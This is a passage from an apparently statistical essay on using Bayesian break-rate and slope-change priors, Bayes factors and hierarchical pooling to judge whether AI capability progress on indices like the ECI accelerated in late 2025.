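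A constant break rate can cause a worse pile-up of prior probability if the analyst also requires a break to have occurred. Koop and Potter's 2004 working paper demonstrates this with 112 years of British coal-mining disasters and a popular prior that Chib introduced in 1998. Under Chib's prior, each regime has a constant but unknown probability of ending each year. Many regimes drawn from it would outlast the data, so requiring exactly one break moves all of that leftover probability to the last possible year, which ends up with 76% of the prior. On the frontier series, the same rule with a known rate of one break in five years would put 54% of the prior on Claude Fable 5.

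With a single break in the coal data, the pile-up hardly affected the posterior, because the Bayes factor for one break over none was above a trillion under either prior. With two breaks, the evidence for the second was weak, so the posterior depended heavily on the prior. Chib's prior produced a large spike of posterior probability at the end of the series and a forecast of more than a one-in-three chance of two or more disasters in the following year, against about one in five with uniform priors. Evidence about the frontier since October 2025 is much closer in strength to the evidence for that second break.

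A misplaced break also does the most damage at the end of the series, because forecasts start there. Koop and Potter simulated 100 observations in which each value was 0.5 times the previous one plus noise, with no break. When they forced one break into the fit, the estimate of the 0.5 coefficient drifted below 0.2 by the end of the series. The break had landed in the last few observations, where it hurt the fit least, and with so little data there, the estimate fell back towards its prior mean of zero. A forced break could similarly pull an estimate of current AI progress towards whatever growth rate the prior assumed for a new regime.

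Their remedy is to let breaks fall after the last observation. The second break can come at any of the $T-2$ dates after the first, whether or not that date is in the sample. The data then contain at most two breaks, and the scores help to determine the actual number. For the 18 records, the prior probability that the second break is still to come is 47%, and the probability that it falls on the last three records drops from 48% to 18%.

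Koop and Potter allowed up to two breaks in this way in quarterly US growth from 1947 to 2006. They found a 96.5% probability that the second break lay outside the data, leaving one break, in the early 1980s. Forcing both breaks into the sample raised the standard deviation of the next quarter's forecast from 0.49 to 0.62 percentage points, because the fit then allowed for a spurious change at the end of the sample.

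The remedy still favors later dates for the second break, although without the spike at the end. The two working papers describe the second date as uniform, but only the gap between the breaks is uniform. The second date is the sum of two uniform gaps, which is not uniform, so the probability that the second break falls on a given date rises through the series from 0.4% to 6%.

This version still requires at least one break in the data. Koop and Potter's more general prior relaxes that by spreading the first break evenly over a period longer than the series. The prior probability of no break is 50% if the period is twice as long as the series, which for the frontier means 6.5 years, and 68% if the period is ten years. Any choice of period implies an assumption about how often trends break, even if every date within it is equally likely.

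### From a yearly rate to one window

A claim that growth changed recently concerns a particular window. If breaks occur at a rate of $\lambda$ a year, a window of $W$ years contains at least one with probability $1-e^{-\lambda W}$, the same formula used for the gaps between releases. The October 2025 question covers the 0.7 years from 7 October to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The table shows the probability of a break in that window at three rates, before and after updating with two Bayes factors.

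| Break rate | Before the scores | After a Bayes factor of 2.15 | After a Bayes factor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten years | 7% | 13% | 10% |
| One in three years | 21% | 36% | 28% |
| One a year | 50% | 69% | 60% |

The prior in this table covers the whole window, so the factor of 1.5 matches it better than the factor of 2.15, which is for a bend on exactly 7 October. The factor of 1.5 averages the factors for the individual dates, weighted by calendar time. It is lower because the average includes dates in spring 2026, and a bend then would have had almost no time to show up in the scores.

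Either way, the final probability varies far more between rows than between columns. Moving from one break in ten years to one a year raises it by 50 percentage points or more, while the scores add between 3 and 19. With a Bayes factor of 1.5, reaching even odds requires a prior probability of 40%, which corresponds to a break every 16 months.

At one break a year, the prior also gives a 16% probability to two or more breaks within the window, almost a third of the probability of any break at all. The Bayes factors only compare a trend with one break to a straight line, so they don't test for multiple breaks. At rates that high, an analyst should use an algorithm that allows several breaks.

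### Learning the rate

Instead of fixing the rate, an analyst can give it a prior of its own and update it with everything else. A convenient choice is the gamma distribution, which covers positive numbers. If the prior has shape $a$ and mean $a/b$, and the series contains $k$ breaks in $t$ years, the posterior mean is

$$E[\lambda\mid k,t]=\frac{a+k}{b+t}$$

The prior therefore acts like $a$ breaks already observed in $b$ years. With $a=1$, a prior mean of 0.2 breaks a year is equivalent to having seen one break in five years, and a mean of 1 is equivalent to having seen one break in one year. The next table shows both priors updated with the 3.24 years of the frontier series, as if we knew how many breaks it contained.

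| Prior mean rate | No break | One break | Two breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 a year | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 1 a year | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.71 |

With one break in the data, the analysts estimate 0.24 and 0.47 breaks per year, which still differ by a factor of two. The first analyst's 95% interval runs from one break in 34 years to one in 18 months. It includes two of the three rates in the window table, and the third is not far outside it.

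A learned rate for the October window should come only from earlier data, since otherwise the same scores count twice. The series had run for 2.57 years before October. Assuming one break in that time, the analysts' probabilities of a break in the next 0.7 years are 16% and 30%, compared with 12% and 41% from their priors alone. Multiplying the odds by the factor of 1.5 then raises the 16% and 30% to 22% and 39%.

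In practice, the number of breaks is unknown. *Bayesian Online Learning of the Hazard Rate in Change-Point Problems* (Wilson, Nassar and Gold, 2010) extends the online algorithm to track the number of breaks so far along with the run length. Each possible count implies an estimate of the break rate, and the algorithm averages over these estimates.

A simpler calculation with the six half-year gains shows how slowly an analyst learns the break rate. Suppose the analyst starts out thinking that rates of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.25 per half-year are equally likely. With noise of 3 points, the gains are 1.8 times as probable at the highest rate as at the lowest. The posterior probabilities are 24%, 32% and 44%, so all three rates are still quite plausible after three years of progress that included the arrival of reasoning models.

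Longer series help estimate how often trends break, but only to a limited extent. *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2006) uses a hierarchical prior to learn about future breaks from past ones. Each regime has its own monthly probability of continuing, drawn from a common beta distribution (a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1). Its two parameters have gamma priors, so every completed regime adds information about how long the next will last.

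Pesaran and colleagues fitted this to monthly US Treasury bill rates from 1947 to 1997 and found six breaks. Even with that much data, both parameters remained uncertain, with posterior means of 28.54 (standard deviation 17.26) and 0.83 (standard deviation 0.44). At those means, a new regime has an average break probability of 2.8% a month, almost three times the raw frequency of six breaks in about 600 months. This is partly because the average gives a three-year regime the same weight as a fifteen-year one.

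Forecasts that allowed for future breaks were still more accurate, with a typical error of 1.36 percentage points over the following five years, against 2.06 for a forecast that used the whole sample and ignored breaks. A frontier series has too few breaks to estimate their rate well. The relative error of a rate estimated from $n$ breaks is roughly $1/\sqrt n$, so estimating it to within about a third takes ten breaks, or thirty years of data at one break every three years.

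### Rates from the history of technology

If an analyst can't estimate the rate of breaks from the series itself, they can look for one in similar trends. The largest survey of abrupt technological progress is *Discontinuous progress investigation*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. It measures a discontinuity by how many years ahead of the extrapolated trend the progress arrived. Discontinuities equal to 10 to 100 years of progress at the earlier rate are classed as moderate, and those of at least 100 years as large.

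The investigation covered 38 trends from 21 case studies. Twenty of the trends had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 15 had a large one. The trends had 88 discontinuities in total, 39 of them large, but these are not all independent because a single event can break several trends at once. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counts ten events that caused a large discontinuity and clearly departed from the past trend, and AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* adds five such events in the 10-to-100-year range.

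More than half of the trends in AI Impacts' sample had a discontinuity, but the researchers went looking for discontinuities, and AI Impacts (2019) describes the cases as probably heavily skewed towards large ones. AI Impacts (2015) offers the result only as a loose upper bound on the frequency in similar trends. A forum post with a less selective sample, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guessed that a closer investigation would confirm a third of those as large and robust. That would be 8% of the technologies, compared with 32% of the trends in AI Impacts' sample.

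Converting a share of trends into a yearly rate also requires knowing how many years of data each trend covers. If the 38 trends averaged 100 years each, 88 discontinuities would amount to one per 43 years of trend data, and the probability of a discontinuity in a 0.7-year window would be 1.6%. If the trends averaged 30 years, the probability would be about 5%.

The stronger objection is that these events differ in kind from a bend in the ECI. Even a moderate discontinuity requires a sudden gain worth ten years of progress, or 125 points at the frontier's pace of about 12.5 points a year before October 2025. The whole rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 was 36 points. The jump at o1-mini, the most abrupt event in the series, was worth about three and a half years at the slow pace before it. A bend from 12.5 to 17 points a year puts the frontier only about three months ahead by June 2026. Smaller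 changes are presumably much more common than discontinuities of that size, so the upper bound doesn't apply to them.

This base rate is biased in a known direction, and an analyst who chose it couldn't have adjusted it to suit the scores. That makes the survey useful for estimating the chance of a gain equal to decades of progress, but it has little bearing on whether growth rose by a third last autumn.

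### Earlier breaks in AI series

Past AI trends are a closer match because their breaks are changes of slope in the same scores. Epoch AI's fit to the ECI has one break in the four years from December 2021 to December 2025. METR's horizons, which start in 2019, have one likely break in nearly seven years. Taken at face value, these frequencies imply about a 16% chance of a break in a 0.7-year window for the ECI and 10% for METR's horizons.

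The sample is tiny, because both series contain the same 2024 speed-up and so provide only one observation between them. Analysts also study these trends closely because something seemed to change, which biases the count of breaks upwards. The published fits bias it downwards, because most of them allowed at most one bend and could not have counted two. Treating the slow year after GPT-4 as a separate regime would give two breaks in four years and raise the window probability to 30%.

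Even so, a range of 10% to 30% is narrower than the window table's 7% to 50%, and it comes from events of the right size and timescale. It corresponds roughly to between one break every seven years and one every two years, though both ends are quite uncertain.

### Causal arguments

A constant rate ignores what developers are doing. Someone who knows that they have adopted a new training method, or that AI systems have taken over part of the research, may expect a break at that particular time. The prior can include this as an extra chance of a break on top of the background rate. With one break in ten years as the background and a 30% chance that a specific new method bends the trend within the window, the prior probability is

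$$1-e^{-0.07}\times0.7\approx35\%$$

If the argument also fixes the date of the break at October, the Bayes factor of 2.15 applies, and the posterior probability is 53%. The causal claim changes the probability more than all the scores since o1-mini do.

Estimating how often new methods change the trend requires counting every method that looked promising at the time. Most of them leave no visible bend. Reasoning models probably did change the trend, but people pick that example because it worked. A steady trend may even depend on a stream of new methods, each taking over as the last one runs out, in which case a new method is a reason to expect the old growth rate to continue.

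The reply is that automated research differs from another training method. A new method raises the frontier once, or for as long as developers can extend it, whereas faster research would directly raise the slope by making new methods arrive more often. This is a good reason to distrust the record of earlier methods, but the analyst then has no record to use, because AI systems have not done much of the research behind any earlier trend. The 30% in the example is therefore a judgement about how much of the research AI systems do and whether that work was what held progress back.

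Any decision to raise the prior should rest on evidence other than the scores. This can include staff surveys, records of who ran which experiments, and measurements of how long research projects take. METR's assessment of Anthropic used this kind of evidence. A steeper index is not a reason to raise the prior, because the Bayes factor already includes it.

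## How large a change the prior expects

The Bayes factor of 2.15 for a bend on 7 October 2025 is based on a prior scale of 5 points a year. This scale sets how large a bend is likely to be if one happens, separately from the break rate, which sets how probable a bend is before seeing the scores. Changing the scale alone can turn the same 13 records from evidence for a bend into evidence against one.

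The scale matters much less for estimating the size of the bend. If there was one, the posterior mean of the slope change is the estimate $\hat d$ of 4.5 points a year, pulled towards zero:

$$E[d\mid y,\text{bend}]=\hat d\cdot\frac{w^2}{w^2+s^2}$$

where $s$ is the standard error of 2.24 and $w$ the prior scale. At a scale of 5 the mean is 3.7 points a year, and at a scale of 50 it is 4.5. Widening the prior further hardly moves it. The Bayes factor drops from 2.15 to 0.33 between the same two scales, and keeps dropping.

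The two results differ because an estimate depends on the shape of the prior near the data, while a Bayes factor also depends on its height there. A normal prior with a scale of 50 is almost flat between 0 and 10 points a year, so it has little effect on which changes in that range look most plausible. But its density at 4.5 is a seventh of the density under a scale of 5, because it spreads the same probability over a much wider range. More data won't remove the Bayes factor's dependence on the prior's height. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) notes that this can surprise people used to Bayesian estimation, where the influence of the prior typically fades as data accumulate.

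### Why a vague prior favours no change

As the comparison with BIC showed, the Bayes factor is close to $(s/w)\,e^{z^2/2}$ when the prior scale $w$ is large. The scores fix the standard error $s$ and $z$ (the estimate divided by $s$), so doubling $w$ roughly halves the Bayes factor. As $w$ grows, the Bayes factor tends to zero however large $z$ is. This is the Lindley–Bartlett result, named after two statisticians who wrote about it in 1957. In *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, Villa and Walker (2015) state that the posterior probability of no effect tends to one as the prior on the effect becomes more uncertain.

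Dennis Lindley's original version of the paradox kept $z$ fixed and increased the number of observations. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (Robert, 2013) gives an example with $z=1.96$ and 16,818 observations. An ordinary significance test gives 95% confidence that the effect is real, while a Bayesian who started at even odds is 95% sure that it isn't. Robert points out that the mathematics is the same if the data stay fixed and the prior widens instead.

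The October bend has a $z$ of 2.0, so it is almost the same case. With even prior odds and a prior scale of 290 points a year, the 13 records give a 95% probability that the trend never bent. Robert doesn't consider this paradoxical. Under that prior, a typical bend would have moved the frontier by nearly 200 points between October and June. The frontier rose by 12 points, which is far more likely under a straight line than under that prior.

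Many analysts use a completely flat prior for slopes. A flat prior on a slope change works well for estimating the change, but it can't be used to test whether the slope changed, because it amounts to a prior with infinite scale. The flat priors on the level and early slope in the October comparison cause no trouble, since both statistical models share them.

As the scale $w$ approaches zero, the bend model becomes indistinguishable from a straight line and the Bayes factor approaches 1, so a very small scale doesn't favor a bend either. The Bayes factor peaks at 2.23 when the scale is about 3.9, and falls below 1 at a scale of about 16.

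### What each scale assumes

The table starts from a 21% chance of a bend in the window, which corresponds to one break every three years. The last column shows bends relative to the earlier growth rate of 12.5 points a year.

| Prior scale (points a year) | Slope change, given a bend | Bayes factor | Bend probability | What the prior assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 ± 0.9 | 1.27 | 25% | Two-thirds of bends change growth by less than a twelfth |
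| 2.5 | 2.5 ± 1.7 | 2.02 | 35% | Two-thirds change it by less than a fifth |
| 5 | 3.7 ± 2.0 | 2.15 | 36% | Two-thirds change it by less than two-fifths |
| 10 | 4.3 ± 2.2 | 1.46 | 28% | One bend in five at least doubles growth or stops it |
| 20 | 4.4 ± 2.2 | 0.80 | 17% | More than half do |
| 50 | 4.5 ± 2.2 | 0.33 | 8% | Four in five do |
| 5, increases only | 3.9 ± 1.9 | 4.16 | 52% | Growth never slows |

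These Bayes factors are for a bend on exactly 7 October. Averaging over the whole window lowers the 36% to 28%, as before.

The two widest scales are hard to defend. At a scale of 50, 40% of bends would make the growth rate negative, even though a series of records can't fall. Someone who chose that scale to stay neutral would be assuming that trends usually break sharply, and that assumption produces the 8%.

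The last row excludes slowdowns, which nearly doubles the Bayes factor because the prior probability that had covered negative changes now covers positive ones. The last row also doubles the prior probability of a speed-up to 21%, from 10.5% under the symmetric prior, where a speed-up is half of the 21% chance of a bend. If the analyst excludes slowdowns but keeps the prior probability of a speed-up at 10.5%, the posterior probability of a speed-up is 33%, close to the 35% under the symmetric prior. Most of the apparent gain from 36% to 52% therefore comes from assuming that speed-ups are twice as likely.

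### Scales from past bends

The obvious way to set the prior's scale is to use the size of earlier changes in slope. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports accelerations of 90% on the ECI in April 2024 and 40% on METR's time horizon in October 2024. For a slope of 12.5 points a year, these would be increases of 11 and 5 points a year. Their root mean square is 8.7, and a prior with that scale gives a Bayes factor of 1.6.

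These two figures probably describe one event, as the previous section noted. They are likely too high as a guide to typical bends, because people notice and publish large changes, whereas a rise of 10% would be lost in the noise. A scale of 5 partly allows for this, but how much to allow is a guess.

Putting the prior on the ratio of new to old growth gives a similar answer. A normal prior on the natural logarithm of that ratio, with a scale of 0.5, implies that two-thirds of bends multiply growth by between 0.61 and 1.65. The log ratios of the two past accelerations have a root mean square of 0.51. The October bend has a log ratio of 0.30, with a standard error of about 0.15, and the Bayes factor is 1.9.

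A ratio prior can't produce negative growth, however wide it is, and it doesn't depend on the size of an ECI point. But it still depends on the spacing of the scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increment as going from 115 to 130.

Estimates of a bend's size can also vary widely within a single dataset. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that, in Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, growth on the company's own version of the index rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86, if the break came at Claude Opus 4.5. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview, gives ratios from 1.86 to 4.28 depending on the breakpoint.

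Claude Opus 4.7, released later, scored about one point above the pre-Mythos trend, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos. A comment under *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes these figures from Anthropic and takes them as a sign that Mythos hadn't accelerated research enough to affect the next AI model. Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos, so it didn't enter the slope calculation. METR's later data on unreleased AI models again supported a bend, with a ratio of 1.9. An analyst who had set the prior's scale from the ratio of 4.28 would have expected typical bends to be far larger.

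### Scales from causal arguments

A causal argument can imply how large a change will be as well as when it will happen. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that accelerating research labour fourfold would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast, though it considers a fourfold acceleration very unlikely. The difference between fourfold and 1.75 matters because people often quote gains in individual productivity as gains in the pace of progress. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff put their own speed-up as high as 12 times. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae, partly because individual gains don't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

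Suppose analysts had applied such forecasts to the public frontier before October. The forecasts were about AI research rather than the ECI, so this example only illustrates how the size of a predicted bend affects its Bayes factor.

| Predicted growth after October, relative to before | Increase (points a year) | Bayes factor against no change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 to 1.3 times, evenly spread | 1.9 to 3.8 | 5.5 |
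| 1.75 times | 9.4 | 0.65 |
| 2 times | 12.5 | 0.01 |

The same scores favour a modest acceleration by more than five to one and count against an immediate doubling by almost ninety to one. Asking only whether the frontier accelerated hides this difference. The scores also limit how far the choice of prior can raise the probability of a change. The highest possible Bayes factor is 7.35, which requires a prior that predicts exactly the change that best fits the scores. With that prior, a starting probability of 21% rises to 66%, the maximum for any prior on the size of the change.

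### Leaving room for a runaway acceleration

Some people expect small bends but also take seriously the possibility of an enormous one. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. Five years of progress in six months would be ten times the earlier pace, or 125 points a year. A normal prior with a scale of 5 gives a change that large almost no probability. Widening the prior enough to make it plausible would make the test much worse at detecting ordinary bends.

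A mixture of two priors avoids the problem. If 90% of bends come from a normal distribution with a scale of 5 and 10% from one with a scale of 50, the Bayes factor is the weighted average

$$0.9\times2.15+0.1\times0.33=1.97$$

Adding the extreme component lowers the original Bayes factor by at most a tenth. A single normal prior would need a scale of 23 to give the same 3% chance to changes of more than 50 points a year, and its Bayes factor would be only 0.69.

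Even this mixture gives a tenfold acceleration a chance of about one in 800 per bend. If forecasters believe the economic models, they should add a separate component for that scenario, centred on very fast growth, and state its weight.

The prior can also treat every doubling in the size of the increase as equally likely, so that an increase of 1 to 2 points is as probable as one of 16 to 32. If the prior covers increases from 1 to 50 points a year, the Bayes factor is 2.6, and raising the upper limit to 500 lowers it only to 1.6. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) finds that priors of this kind delay the collapse of the Bayes factor as the range widens. The upper limit matters less than the width of a normal prior does, but the analyst still has to choose both limits.

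The scores are evidence against a runaway in October. Given a bend, they lower the probability that it came from the wide component from 10% to 1.7%. This applies only to the bend being tested, so a forecaster still needs the wide component for a break that might happen next year. The scores to June 2026 contain no information about the size of such a break.

### The case for sceptical and permissive priors

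One reason sceptics expect small changes is Naam's point that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark. This supports a small prior scale for changes in practical usefulness, but not for changes in the ECI, whose slope could change sharply because developers improve models fastest on those tasks.

The second reason is that growth might slow. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits a sigmoid to METR's time horizons and places recent progress in the roughly linear middle of the curve. If the horizon grows by a constant number of hours each year, each doubling takes longer than the last, so the growth rate on a log scale would already be falling. The fit uses every data point, which leaves none to test its forecasts, and the paper says a plateau isn't certain. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, but it is enough to make a prior that allows only increases look like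 a strong assumption.

People who favour permissive priors reply that past bends are a poor guide if AI systems are starting to do the research, because a small prior scale assumes that the future will resemble a period when humans did nearly all the work. Zvi writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates make dramatic differences in when things happen. He thinks it is a clear mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 no meaningful probability. But he also worries that others are overreacting, and asks whether they are really so sensitive to the exact points on Anthropic's graph.

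Sceptical and permissive forecasters disagree less about October than about what happens afterwards. Prior scales from 2.5 to 10 cover most of the sceptical and moderately permissive views and give a bend probability between 28% and 36%. The heavy tail that permissive forecasters want has almost no effect on that probability, but it could dominate a forecast for 2028.

### Are Bayes factors worth reporting?

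Many Bayesian statisticians, most famously Andrew Gelman, dislike Bayes factors. They object that no growth rate stays exactly constant, so it is pointless to test whether the change is exactly zero. They prefer to estimate the size of the change and judge a statistical model by its predictions. Robert mentions Gelman's use of posterior predictive checks, which compare the real data with data simulated from the fitted model, as a way to bypass the dispute.

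In the October example, averaging over the bent and straight lines gives a current growth rate of 14.4 points a year with a prior scale of 50, 15.0 with a scale of 5, and 15.5 with a prior that allows only increases. The bend probability ranges from 8% to 52% across those priors, but the one-year forecasts differ by about a point, which is much smaller than the measurement error in a typical score.

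One can also test whether growth changed by more than some minimum amount, such as one point a year, instead of whether it changed at all. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) describes replacing a single value with an interval like this, so that one continuous prior can cover both hypotheses. The posterior probability of a change larger than one point is then 92% with a prior scale of 5, and 95% with a scale of 50 or a flat prior.

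The problem of vague priors has disappeared, but with a single normal prior, the scale also determines how probable near-constant growth is before the scores arrive. A scale of 5 gives it 16%, and a scale of 50 gives it less than 2%. An analyst who thinks that trends usually continue would reject both figures as too low. Robert argues that testing makes sense when there is a reason, from before the data, to treat one value as special. For AI progress, the reason would be that a trend normally persists unless something new happens in research or investment. That is plausible enough to justify concentrating some probability near zero change, even if growth is never exactly constant.

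Defenders of Bayes factors say that the dependence on the prior reflects real uncertainty. Two people who disagree about how large an acceleration would be should also disagree about whether a rise of 4.5 points a year is one. A test that gave them the same answer would fix the prior scale for both of them, as BIC does with its implicit scale of 8.

The prior's scale also matters less when the evidence is strong. METR's ratio of 1.9 for Anthropic gave a Bayes factor of about 500 with a scale of 0.5 on the log ratio. The Bayes factor would still be above 100 with a scale of 5, which absurdly implies that a typical bend multiplies or divides growth by about 150. Both Bayes factors are calculated from METR's interval taken at face value. On the public frontier, a tenfold increase in the scale reverses the conclusion because there was so little evidence.

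A single Bayes factor is therefore a poor summary. The averaged growth rate is more stable and more useful for forecasting. Supporting a claim that something changed still requires the Bayes factor, reported with the range of values it takes across prior scales that someone could seriously defend.

### Checking the prior and the calculation

Prior predictive simulation tests whether a prior is plausible before fitting the model to data. The analyst draws parameters from the prior, generates the scores they imply, and looks for impossible results. For example, suppose the score is about 150 in October 2025, the old growth rate is 12.5 points a year, and the trend bends. With a prior scale of 5, 95% of simulated frontiers lie between 152 and 165 by June 2026, before adding noise. With a scale of 50, the range is 93 to 224. The bottom of that range is below the score of LLaMA-7B, a small AI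 model from early 2023, so a few minutes of simulation would be enough to rule that prior out.

A grid shows how the answer changes when several assumptions vary together. This one combines the prior scale with the break rates from the previous section:

| Prior scale | One break in ten years | One in three years | One a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 13% | 35% | 67% |
| 5 | 13% | 36% | 69% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 60% |
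| 50 | 2% | 8% | 25% |
| 5, increases only | 23% | 52% | 81% |

Varying the scale within its defensible range of 2.5 to 10 changes the bend probability by at most 9 percentage points, while varying the break rate changes it by 50 or more. An analyst with limited time should therefore focus on the break rate, provided the scale isn't extreme.

Grids become unwieldy when a statistical model has dozens of parameters. Kallioinen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, propose raising the prior or the likelihood to a power $\alpha$ close to 1, then measuring how much the posterior moves. This strengthens the influence of the prior or likelihood if $\alpha$ is above 1 and weakens it if $\alpha$ is below 1. Power-scaling a normal prior with scale $w$ changes its scale to $w/\sqrt\alpha$. Power-scaling the likelihood is roughly like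 changing the number of observations.

In the October example, raising the prior to the powers 0.8 and 1.25 changes the Bayes factor only to 2.07 and 2.21. Raising the likelihood to the same powers changes it to 1.6 and 3.2, so a few more or fewer records would affect it much more than a small adjustment to the prior's scale.

This result could also mislead because the Bayes factor is near its peak at a scale of 5, where small changes in the scale have little effect. Reaching a scale of 50 would require raising the prior to a power of 0.01. Kallioinen and colleagues warn that a clean result means only that the check found no sensitivity to power-scaling. The posterior could still be sensitive to other changes, such as using a different shape of prior or removing GPT-4 from the longer series.

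Simulation-based calibration checks whether the analysis computes its probabilities correctly. The analyst simulates thousands of series on the real release dates, puts a bend in 21% of them with its size drawn from the prior, and runs the full analysis on each series. Of the series given a bend probability near 36%, about 36% should contain a bend. A mismatch suggests a coding error or a bad approximation, which is a real risk in models that need numerical sampling.

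The calibration check doesn't test whether the prior matches reality, because the simulations use the same prior as the analysis. Suppose real bends have a scale of 5 and an analyst assumes 50. Given records like the 13 here, the analyst reports an 8% probability of a bend, but 36% of such series contain one. The analyst's code would still pass the calibration check. Simulating from one prior and analysing with another shows how much error a wrong scale would cause.

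### What to disclose

A reader can't interpret a bend probability without knowing the prior break rate and the prior distribution of break sizes, including whether that distribution allows slowdowns. The analyst should also report the Bayes factor, so that readers who assume a different break rate can calculate their own probability. They should state which scores and which edition of the index they used, whether they chose the break date before seeing the scores, and how they treated shared measurement error.

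The most useful disclosure is just two numbers, the estimated slope change and its standard error, because anyone can then put their own prior scale into the formula. Readers can do this for Anthropic's benchmark scores, using the ratio and interval METR published, but Anthropic's redactions keep them from doing it for METR's broader judgement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic's complaint that METR's report "is missing too much", and reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

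The 13 public frontier records from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 in Epoch AI's September 2026 table give a slope change of 4.5 ± 2.2 points a year for a bend on 7 October 2025, which is close to the best-fitting date. If trends break once every three years and slope changes in either direction have a standard deviation of 5 points a year, the probability of a bend is 36% if its date is treated as known and 28% if it could fall anywhere in the window. With the date known, the probability ranges from 13% for one break every ten years to 69% for one a year. Errors shared across the index could remove the estimated slope change or double it.

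## Pooling growth rates across benchmarks

When a single series has only 13 records, the prior mostly determines the probability of a bend. Other benchmarks could supply more data, since a real acceleration in AI research ought to speed up progress on many tests at once. But growth rates can differ between tests for good reasons, so the analyst has to decide how much to infer about one test from a speed-up on another.

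Benchmarks come in different units, so the log ratio of new to old growth is again the convenient measure of a slope change. Let $d_b$ be that log ratio for benchmark $b$, with 0 meaning no change and 0.69 a doubling. If the growth rate before the break at date $c$ is $g_b$, the trend is

$$y=a_b+g_b\big[\min(t,c)+e^{d_b}\max(0,\,t-c)\big]$$

### No pooling, complete pooling and partial pooling

With no pooling, the analyst fits each benchmark separately, and results on one have no effect on the others. Complete pooling assumes that growth changed by the same ratio everywhere and estimates that one ratio from all the data. Partial pooling assumes that the ratios differ, but that they come from a common distribution whose mean and spread the data help to determine:

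$$\hat d_b\sim N(d_b,\,s_b^2),\qquad d_b\sim N(\mu,\,\omega^2)$$

Here $\hat d_b$ is the estimate from benchmark $b$ alone, $s_b$ is its standard error, $\mu$ is the common mean and $\omega$ is the between-benchmark spread. The statistical model reduces to complete pooling when $\omega$ is zero and approaches no pooling as $\omega$ becomes very large.

For a given spread, the common mean is a weighted average in which each benchmark has weight $1/(s_b^2+\omega^2)$. The standard error of the mean is one over the square root of the summed weights. Each benchmark's own estimate then moves part of the way towards the mean:

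$$E[d_b]=\frac{\omega^2\,\hat d_b+s_b^2\,\hat\mu}{\omega^2+s_b^2}$$

Noisy benchmarks move further than precise ones, and all of them move further when the spread is small.

In an invented example, four benchmarks have log slope ratios of 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.0, with standard errors of 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Growth on the first three sped up by factors of 1.8 to 2.5, and growth on the fourth didn't change. The table shows results for three values of the spread.

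| | Own estimate | Spread 1 | Spread 0.3 | Spread 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First benchmark | 0.9 ± 0.3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Second benchmark | 0.6 ± 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Third benchmark | 0.8 ± 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Fourth benchmark | 0.0 ± 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Common mean | | 0.59 ± 0.53 | 0.64 ± 0.24 | 0.67 ± 0.18 |

The common mean hardly changes, but its standard error triples, and the fourth benchmark's estimate changes a lot. The probability that growth on the fourth benchmark sped up is 50% based on its own data alone, 60% with a spread of 1, 93% with a spread of 0.3 and practically 100% with complete pooling.

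The spread also determines what we can infer from the four results about a skill that no benchmark covers. The probability that progress has sped up on a fifth benchmark drawn from the same distribution is 95% if the spread is 0.3 and 70% if it is 1.

### Four benchmarks can't determine the spread

Because so much depends on the spread between benchmarks, it makes sense to estimate it. The four results are 1.4 times as probable with a spread of 0 as with a spread of 0.3, and about 8 times as probable with a spread of 0 as with a spread of 1. They are evidence against very large differences between benchmarks, but they can't distinguish complete pooling (a spread of 0) from moderate pooling (a spread of 0.3).

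More precise scores would help only to a degree, because the small number of benchmarks also limits the estimate of the spread across them. Even if the analyst knew every benchmark's slope change exactly, four benchmarks would give a 95% interval for the spread from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the sample standard deviation of the slope changes. The relative error in a spread estimated from $J$ exactly known values is roughly $1/\sqrt{2(J-1)}$, which is 41% for four benchmarks. Reducing it to 20% takes about 14 benchmarks.

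The prior on the spread therefore strongly affects the estimates, and priors that look harmless can give very different results. *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) demonstrated this with experiments that measured the effect of test coaching in eight schools. Statisticians often put an inverse-gamma prior on the square of the spread because it simplifies the mathematics, and they set both of its parameters to a small number such as 0.001 in the hope of making it uninformative. In the schools data, that prior had a sharp peak near zero and forced the eight estimates together.

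This happens because, in all such models, noise could have produced the differences between groups, however large they look. The probability of the data therefore stays above zero as the spread shrinks to zero. The data can never rule out a spread of zero, so a prior with a spike there keeps much of its influence.

Applying four priors to the invented benchmarks gives these averages over all possible spreads:

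| Prior on the spread | Fourth benchmark's estimate |
|---|---|
| Inverse-gamma, both parameters 1 | 0.18 |
| Flat | 0.41 |
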